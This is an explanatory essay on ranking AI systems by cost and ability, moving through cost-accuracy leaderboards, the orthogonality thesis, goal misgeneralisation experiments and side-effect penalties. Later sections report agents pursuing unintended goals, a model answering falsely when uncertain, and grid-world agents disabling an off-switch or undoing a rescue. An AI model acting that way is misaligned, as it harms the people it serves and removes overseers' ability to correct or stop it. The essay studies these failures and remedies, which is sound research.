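*AI Agents That Matter* called for evaluations that control for cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine language models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. The most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven. On a test of scientific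 data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30 percent and cost about five times as much as o4-mini, which scored 27 percent.

The software around a model mattered too. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Even the unit of cost can change the result. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on when cost was measured in dollars, but for three when it was measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process and produce. Dollars show what a buyer pays, but prices can change suddenly. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen 80 percent since its release, which could put the model on the frontier without any change in its abilities.

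In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's records. On 48 software repair tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78, while a rival's cost $34.16 and completed seven fewer repairs. Taken at face value, each additional repair cost about $19.50, so the leader was the better buy for anyone who valued a repair at more than that. But with so few tasks, the difference in repairs could be due to chance. Even if every task on which two agents differ favours the same agent, their test needs at least six such tasks, or 12.5 percentage points here, for the difference to be statistically significant. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises that minimum further.

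In 27 of 35 comparisons between neighboring systems on the cost-accuracy frontiers of seven benchmarks, the evidence was too weak to confirm that the more expensive system was more accurate. The systems may still differ in accuracy, since only about 5 percent of pairs in the software repair test were clearly within ten points of each other. Many rankings by cost and accuracy are therefore provisional, and a buyer with a large workload has good reason to pay for a longer test.

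Srinivasan and Menzies also found that the typical published cost was accurate, but some were badly wrong. One run that cost about $41.76 was listed at $489.29, apparently because stored text was counted twice. Retrying a failed task may also cost more than the average attempt, because the tasks that agents usually failed cost $4.38 per attempt, against $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty.

ARC Prize publishes the cost per task beside each score. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task. A year earlier, a preview version of o3 had scored about 88 percent for an estimated $4,500 per task. The scores alone show a small improvement, but the cost fell by a factor of almost 400.

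### Ergo against Opus 5.5

Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, on December 1, 2026. The figures in Amazon (2026) closely resemble the example of X and Y. On Amazon's own test of software engineering, Ergo succeeded on 65.4 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 85.3 percent. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division says Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Opus and cost a tenth as much. That implies about 50 minutes and $14.10 per task for Opus.

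At those prices, Opus is the better choice for a single try if a success is worth more than about $64. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. If failures are independent, Opus is cheaper per accepted result when each review costs more than about $40, or half an hour of a reviewer's time at $80 an hour.

The order also changes with the budget. A team with 100 such tasks and $141 can run Ergo once on every task and expect about 65 successes, or run Opus on ten tasks and expect eight or nine. With $1,410, it can run Opus on every task and expect about 85 successes, more than Ergo achieves with one try per task. If the team can check the results reliably for free, it can do at least as well for about $629 by running Ergo first and using Opus only for the failures.

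Some pairs of models keep the same order at every budget. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on 58.6 percent of the tasks in Amazon's test, took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58. Ergo succeeded more often and was faster and cheaper, so on average results from this test, Kimi is not the better choice at any budget. The order differs on other tests. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi scored 77.9 percent, Ergo 74.2 and Opus 71.3. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scored 21.3 percent and Opus 61.2.

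The price ratio on a buyer's own work may also differ from Amazon's ten to one. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien gave Ergo and Opus a podcast transcript and had them prepare titles, links and a summary. Both took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus produced 32 verified links and Ergo 20, so each of Opus's 12 additional links cost about six or seven cents. Bien ran each model only once.

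Speed can also improve quality. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) cites Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud division, who argues that agents repeatedly test and improve their results, so a faster model can attempt harder problems in the same time. This works only if the model can recognise its own mistakes.

A model that costs less and scores higher isn't necessarily better if the score ignores how bad its errors are. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on an index of nine tests, one point above Claude Fable 5, and cost less. But Opus 5 tends to answer even when it is uncertain, and its rate of false answers rose to 50 percent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details, though the leak is far worse for most users.

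### Definitions that include cost

Legg and Hutter's score ignores how much computation an agent uses. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel added it in a measure called *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, which comes from *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). The measure takes an agent's success at each goal in each environment and divides it by the computing resources used. If those resources are a fixed amount Q for each goal and environment, the formula is

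score = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g) / Q,

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent with policy π achieves the goal.

This assumes that a system that costs twice as much must achieve twice as much to be equally good. With dollars as the resource, Y scores 0.65 / 1 = 0.65 and X scores 0.85 / 10 = 0.085. A system that costs one cent and succeeds once in a hundred tries scores 1, more than either. This ranking is right for someone who can check answers for free and retry independently, since the score is then the number of successes per dollar. It would be a bad way to choose a surgeon, because under this rule, once the success rate reaches 50%, no improvement in reliability could justify more than doubling the price.

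Yudkowsky also wanted to divide an agent's optimisation power, his measure of what it achieves, by the resources it uses. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (October 2008), Yudkowsky conceded much of the objection and asked economists for a better idea. If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the minds may not be equally well designed. Yudkowsky still wanted to count resources because natural selection would otherwise look as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution took 3.85 billion years to produce its impressive designs, and he expects that engineers with the same time and number of experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

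Hanson proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output for every combination of inputs. For example, one agent might solve 60 percent of problems with a minute for each and 65 percent with an hour, while another improves from 30 to 90 percent. The first is better with a minute and the second with an hour, so their production functions show which agent to choose for a given time limit but not which is better overall. Yudkowsky accepted that comparing agents with equal resources might give only a partial order. That seems the most defensible version of the economic definition, because it ranks one agent above another overall only if the first does at least as well with every amount of resources.

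Market prices could combine different resources, such as memory and processing time, into one cost. Yudkowsky replied that this only "palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. Prices also can't measure the intelligence of the economy that sets them. But for a company choosing between Ergo and Opus, market prices are the right exchange rate, since they determine what else it could buy with the money.

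*Bounded optimality* avoids a separate charge for resources. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the given environment:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run and V is how well the agent does in environment E. Consider a chess computer that loses if it takes more than a minute over a move. A program that needs an hour to find perfect moves would lose every game on it, while one that finds decent moves in 50 seconds could be bounded optimal. On a much faster machine, the first program might be the better one.

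Under this definition, the environment determines how much a late answer is worth, and therefore how to weigh time against quality. That is more realistic than dividing by computing time, because the last second before a deadline can matter far more than the first. The machine is fixed, so the definition can't be used to judge whether a better machine would be worth its price. It also can't be used to rank agents on different machines, or to rank any agents without a stated environment and objective.

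Exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program has this property if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well as any rival when given a machine faster by some constant factor. If the factor is ten, a program ten times slower than its best rival can still qualify. The property is useful for designing programs that will remain good as computers improve, but it ignores constant-factor differences in speed, which matter most when comparing the prices of X and Y.

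A program can qualify even without information about how the value of an answer falls with time, in which case it is called universal. One method is to run a program with a limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. If someone interrupts this process at any point after the first second, the longest finished run has had at least about a quarter of the total time.

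José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe applied a similar idea to testing. In 2010, they proposed an intelligence test that an examiner can stop at any time, with a longer test giving a more accurate score. It starts with simple environments and moves to more complex ones when the agent does well, or to simpler ones when it does badly. To measure complexity, they use a formula by Leonid Levin:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂ of its running time.

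One additional bit of program therefore counts as much as doubling the running time. This weighting applies to the environments, so it determines which questions count as hard. The agent's own time is counted differently. The test runs on a clock, so an agent that thinks for longer gets fewer chances to earn rewards. Fast and slow agents can therefore take the same test, but the examiner still has to decide how much time to allow, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as with Legg and Hutter's quick agent and explorer.

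### Intelligence or power

If intelligence is defined only by results, an agent may count as more intelligent just for being rich. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objects to Legg and Hutter's informal definition because a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making the person more intelligent. A reader replied that in Legg and Hutter's formal theory, money is part of the environment. Unlike its policy, an agent's money does not carry over from one environment to another.

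That answers the objection about money. The original author replied that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, and suggested a different distinction. Intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that serve its values and carry them out, while money and strength mainly help with carrying them out. A well-meaning person with a harmful plan might abandon it after becoming more intelligent, but would probably do more harm after becoming richer. The distinction is useful, although money can also buy advice and education.

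The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, came to a similar view after defining intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. By that definition, Patel writes, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that political power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

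The obvious way to compare the intelligence of two agents is to give them the same resources and see which does better. This works well when the resource is money or political office, but less well when it is computing power, which a program can spend but also uses to think. Someone who pays for three attempts by a system instead of one seems to have bought more computing power, not a more intelligent system. But if a developer builds a system that makes three attempts internally and returns the best one, most people would call that system more capable, even though its behaviour and cost could be exactly the same as in the first case.

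A program needs a computer to run, so anyone comparing programs has to decide how much hardware to include. A reader of Patel's essay argued that thousands of almost identical copies of an AI could cooperate in ways that people would find hard to stop. Whether to call this intelligence or power depends on whether the agent is one copy or the whole group. For predicting what the group could do, the label matters less than how the group's performance changes with the number of copies and the computing power available to each. More computing does not always help. In 21 of the 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, letting a model reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

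## Whether ability can be separated from goals

Giving two agents the same resources makes their results comparable if both want the same thing. Comparing agents that want different things requires an ability that could have served either goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) makes the best-known case for such an ability. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, on the other. According to his orthogonality thesis, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

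### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's defence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use this skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom does not claim that such a machine would be rational in every sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

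Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any goal, with two exceptions. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, because an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A very simple mind may also lack the memory for a complicated goal, so Armstrong excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

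The first argument starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which can pursue any measurable goal expressed as a reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources designing a machine that could exist and would serve the agent's goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goals, both this designer and a human society with a million years to try would fail to design such a machine. AIXI can perform terribly with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, so the argument also requires a sensible prior, whatever the goal.

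Armstrong also points out that people already pursue a huge range of goals, and even more when someone threatens them. A person with a gun to their head may work hard at whatever the gunman wants, without becoming any more or less intelligent. An AI could contain both roles, with one part forcing another to work toward a goal.

Another argument uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. An ordinary agent with any goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that serves the goal best. The agent and the oracle together would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. So if some goals are incompatible with superintelligence, nobody can build an oracle.

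The oracle also lets us define equal intelligence for agents with different goals without a universal score. Two such agents are equally intelligent if they rely on the same oracle. But to rank two different oracles, we must still choose what they should predict, as with Chen's definition of intelligence as prediction.

### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal may be hard in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a stronger version, in which creating an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. For example, if aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them.

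The example is good evidence that planning for paperclips requires no unusual kind of thinking, but not evidence about how often training would produce an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. Jessica Taylor makes a similar distinction in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, noting that every combination of intelligence and goal might exist mathematically, but some are far more natural and likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim that any combination is possible and then reasoning as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated.

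Calling two agents with different goals equally able may require only that the same ability can be combined with either goal. But someone who sees a real system succeed at one goal and expects it to do equally well at another is assuming that its ability is separate from its goal.

### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental reasoning but object to how people use it. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival as follows:

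1. Developers could realistically build superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

In the first premise, superintelligence means something like human intelligence but far better in nearly every area. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*. The second premise is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. They think each premise is true when read this way, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

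One way to repair the argument is to use general intelligence in both premises. But people can reflect on their goals, and sometimes revise them and act on the new ones. A mind that far exceeds people in nearly every area should be able to do the same, so the second premise would need new arguments.

The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that AlphaGo plays Go far better than any person but threatens nobody, because it never considers anything beyond the board. A more advanced version might become dangerous if it realised that it can't win when it is switched off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they ask why a system that can take such a broad view could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general,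 who must keep deciding which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. A superintelligent machine could think about whether its goal is a good one. But suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

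A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips might change that goal under threat. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that will destroy the machine and all the paperclips it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. If the machine agrees, the stronger AI will help maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine accepts because changing its goal leads to more paperclips than keeping it would.

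The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason never really had paperclips as its final goal. He admits this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable. That assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold.

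The dispute is therefore about whether intelligence includes revising one's goals. Häggström can accept that it includes the ability to think about them. If it also includes revising them well, ranking by intelligence requires a view about which goals are worth having, so the ranking is no longer independent of goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids this by separating intelligence, which is for pursuing a goal, from wisdom, which is for asking whether the goal deserves to be pursued. This keeps the ranking independent of goals, but only by excluding from intelligence something that Müller and Cannon consider part of it.

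Häggström is right that being able to question a goal does not by itself give an agent a reason to drop it. But the paperclip machine has a single, explicit goal that it can consult whenever it has to choose. Häggström suggests that people don't know their final goals that clearly and may not have any. Whether ability can be separated from goals in agents like that depends on how they work.

### A planner and a trained policy in a small maze

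*Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay about how developers build AI systems, distinguishes the claim that developers can design an agent for any goal from the claim that an agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. The second claim fits an agent made of three separate parts: a *world model* that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that ranks those results, and a planner that looks for the best plan. Replacing the reward function changes the agent's goal without changing the other parts.

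Many reinforcement learning agents learn directly which action to take in each situation, without separate parts for goals and ability. What they learn depends on the reward they received in training.

Suppose a mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a four-by-four grid, with cheese in the top right corner, six moves away. A planner with a map simulates all 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves up, down, left or right, and picks one that reaches the cheese. A trained policy is a table of 15 entries, one move for each square without cheese. It sends the mouse right until the mouse reaches the wall, and then up. Both agents always get the cheese, but the table needs only six look-ups.

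If the cheese moves to the top left corner, the planner can use the same map and search once it has the new location. The table still sends the mouse along the bottom and up the right side, so the mouse misses the cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of the 15 squares other than the start, the table succeeds with probability 6/15, because its usual route includes only 6 of them.

| Agent | Cheese top right | Cheese top left | Cheese on a random square | Cost |
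|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4,096 simulated sequences |
| Table for one goal | 100% | 0% | 40% | 15 stored moves |
| Table for every goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 225 stored moves |

The last row describes a policy trained separately for each of the 15 places where the cheese could be. It is as flexible as the planner and almost as fast as the first table, but it needs 15 times as much storage and training on every goal. Realistic environments have far too many possible goals for this. A better planner could avoid examining the same square twice, but it would still do more work per run than the table.

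An agent's knowledge can also be specialised. An agent trained only to reach the top right corner may never learn what is on the left side of the maze, so adding a planner later would not help it reach places there. Keeping information that is useless for the current goal but might be useful for another takes memory and training. The essay attributes this trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorems, but the maze example can be explained without them. The planner takes more computation because it works out answers that the table has stored.

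Whether the planner or the table ranks higher therefore depends on how often the cheese moves. The table is better if the cheese never moves, and the planner is probably better if it moves often, even though it uses more resources. A reader of the essay thinks large models trained on broad data fall somewhere between the two. They can pursue any goal that people would plausibly have, at least before developers train them further to achieve particular outcomes.

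### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network agent on many mazes in which the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still found its way to the top right corner and ignored the cheese. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. An agent that got stuck or moved at random would have lost its skill.

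Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. In CoinRun, an agent learned to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

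*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

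Doing nothing would have earned the agent about zero, so its skill lowered its score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this can happen with a planner that misjudges which results are good. A more accurate world model may only help it reach the wrong ones. The better planner then ranks lower on the developers' objective but higher on the one it is pursuing.

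An agent may score low because it has lost skill or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. To tell these apart, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored agents on the goal they seemed to be pursuing, which played no part in their training. The agents did well enough on it to suggest that they had kept their skill. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why training can produce the wrong goal. Two goals may lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, so an agent that performs well in training may have learned either one.

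These experiments are good evidence that an agent can stay skilled while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. They are much weaker evidence that its ability could serve any goal. The goals the agents pursued were closely related to the intended ones, since both led to high rewards in training. The agents in the mazes and CoinRun also could not take on a new goal on request. Training can also make agents more likely to pursue the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

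Shah and colleagues tentatively define an agent as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. By this definition, an agent may be capable of things it never does. But whether its ability could serve a new goal is a matter of degree, because it depends on how much retraining the goal requires.

An agent's goal may not be located in a single part of it. The CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right, not to stay where the critic's values were highest. Langosco and colleagues warn that the actor could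 therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one.

### Whether selection favours some goals

Even if high ability can go with almost any goal, the processes that produce able agents may favour some goals over others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but argues that training, self-improvement and competition are unlikely to produce one. Such an agent would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither problem and would tend to win. The essay predicts that the most successful agents will increasingly pursue intelligence itself, though this need not make them kind to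 people.

The disadvantages might be small, however. A paperclip maximiser can pursue knowledge and resources as a means to more paperclips, and it may only occasionally have to check that they still serve its goal. One reader pointed out that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might outcompete very intelligent ones. An agent that defeated all its rivals early would also face less pressure to change. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that staying in control would still require a lot of intelligence. That may be true, but an agent can be very intelligent without making intelligence a final goal.

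The essay offers no experiments, but it says what would count against it, such as increasingly capable models that keep their training goals through major changes in how they understand the world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a satisfactory general way to formalise a related claim, that power is useful for almost any final goal.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't work without values. An agent has far too many possible actions to examine each one, so it needs a way to pick out the relevant ones. Evolution gave animals values that do this. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Language models learn human values along with facts because the texts they learn from contain both. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes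 as many paperclips as possible, Heylighen expects that it will never suggest using human flesh. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that forcing one to maximise a single quantity would make it less intelligent.

The point about relevance is a good objection to planners that check every possible sequence of moves. The planner in the maze had 4,096 sequences to check, but for a plan of sixty moves it would have about 10³⁶. Real planners need shortcuts, and shortcuts learned while pursuing some goals may work badly for others. But knowing what is relevant is different from caring about it. For example, a burglar and a locksmith have different goals but need to notice much the same things about a lock.

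Heylighen also says that language models get their goals from users' prompts and adapt readily to different contexts. That makes them more like the planner than the table for one goal, although their training may still suit them to some goals better than others.

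## Side effects of objectives that leave things out

An agent that readily takes on any goal can still do harm if the goal leaves something out. People who set a task rarely write down everything they care about. Their *intended objective* includes all of it, while the *proxy objective* is the measurable substitute they use to train or score the agent. A *side effect* is a change in the world that the proxy objective neither rewards nor penalises. If greater skill makes harmful side effects worse, the agent that ranks highest on the proxy objective can rank lowest on the intended one.

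Suppose a town council lets an AI system divide 100 hours of staff time a week between answering letters and repairing playgrounds. The council values each service at the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours matter most. But the system's reward counts only the hours spent on letters. Before the system takes over, staff spend 20 hours on letters and 80 on repairs. The table compares three systems that differ in how well they find hours to move from repairs to letters.

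| | Hours on letters (stated objective) | Hours on repairs | Value to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| Weak system | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Medium system | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Strong system | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The strong system ranks first on the stated objective but last on the intended one. Moving hours from repairs to letters helps at first because letters had too few, but each further hour improves letters less and harms repairs more.

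The loss occurs because both services draw on the same hours. If the system answered letters with spare computing time, the playgrounds would be no worse off. A strong system rewarded for both services would choose the best split, 50 hours each, so ability isn't the problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

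The council's loss stops growing when repairs reach zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, such a loss has no limit. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes that people care about. People's utility U(s) and resource use C(s) both rise with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. The agent's proxy for U(s) rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.

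If the agent optimises this proxy until the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could cut it a little more and use the freed resources for something that earns reward.

The main theorem concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least some level u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

Roughly, the set of possible states with utility at least u is bounded if changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this set is bounded for every u, fully optimising any proxy that omits some attributes brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

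For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for only one of two services. Both start at level 0, and raising one lowers the other by the same amount. A service at level z is worth 1 − 2^(−z), and negative levels represent a backlog of neglected work. When the agent has raised the rewarded service to level 3, that service is worth 0.875 and the other is worth −7, for a total of about −6.1. At level 10, the total is about −1,022. The rewarded service can never be worth more than 1, while the loss from the other roughly doubles with each step.

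Suppose instead that returns don't diminish and a service at level z is worth z. Every gain then cancels an equal loss, and the total stays at 0 however far the agent goes, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this set is unbounded, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without the guaranteed loss.

The theorem describes the eventual outcome but not the point at which the loss begins, so it does not rule out that a limited agent, like the council's weak system, does more good than harm.

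### Two remedies and their combination

One remedy is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the listed attributes as people do. In the council's case, repairs would stay at 80 hours and the value at 13.4. This prevents the loss but also the initial gain, because there are no other hours to move.

The other remedy is for people to update the proxy regularly or switch the agent off. At each update, they reward the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. The council would reward letters until both services had 50 hours, and then stop the system. This requires an agent that does not waste resources and changes the world little between updates. If the agent may waste resources, only switching it off immediately can guarantee against a loss.

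Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content to illustrate how combining the remedies can lead to the best possible state. The site's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the four values' squares cannot exceed 100.

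Suppose revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and cannot fall below zero. An agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. With the combined remedy, people reward one of the attributes that are most valuable at the margin and one of the least valuable, and the agent holds the rest constant. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and raises utility to 18. Trading engagement against well-being then brings all four to 5 and raises utility to 20, the maximum.

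However, an agent can hold an attribute constant only if it can detect changes in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of damage that they can detect without a complete list of these attributes.

### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

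total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. With a suitable β, it outweighs the few seconds an agent would save by breaking a vase while crossing a room, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

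Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts how many states have become harder to reach:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0).

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, smaller if getting there from s takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible. Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight states, and ignore the number of steps. An agent that breaks one vase can reach only four of the eight states, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one reachable state and raises the penalty to 0.875. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. But relative reachability still adds only 0.125 for the third vase, and it penalizes breaking a valuable vase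 no more than breaking a cheap one.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach states. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and define its reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing).

Q_i(s, a) is how much the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Suppose one auxiliary goal requires the vase and another requires a crate, and doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable on each. Breaking the vase reduces the attainable points on the first goal to 0, so the penalty is λ × 10/20 = 0.5λ. The penalty also counts gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

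### Choosing the baseline

Using the *starting state* as the baseline penalises the agent for every change, including those it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid-world restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP took the sushi away to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible.

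The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Penalizing an agent for departing from this baseline can lead it to undo its own work. In another grid world, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

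The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once. To detect delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks three steps later, the designers also have to simulate the steps that follow.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each.

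| Agent | Don't wedge the crate | Don't hit the person | Don't disable the off-switch | Don't undo the rescue | Don't block the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
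| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

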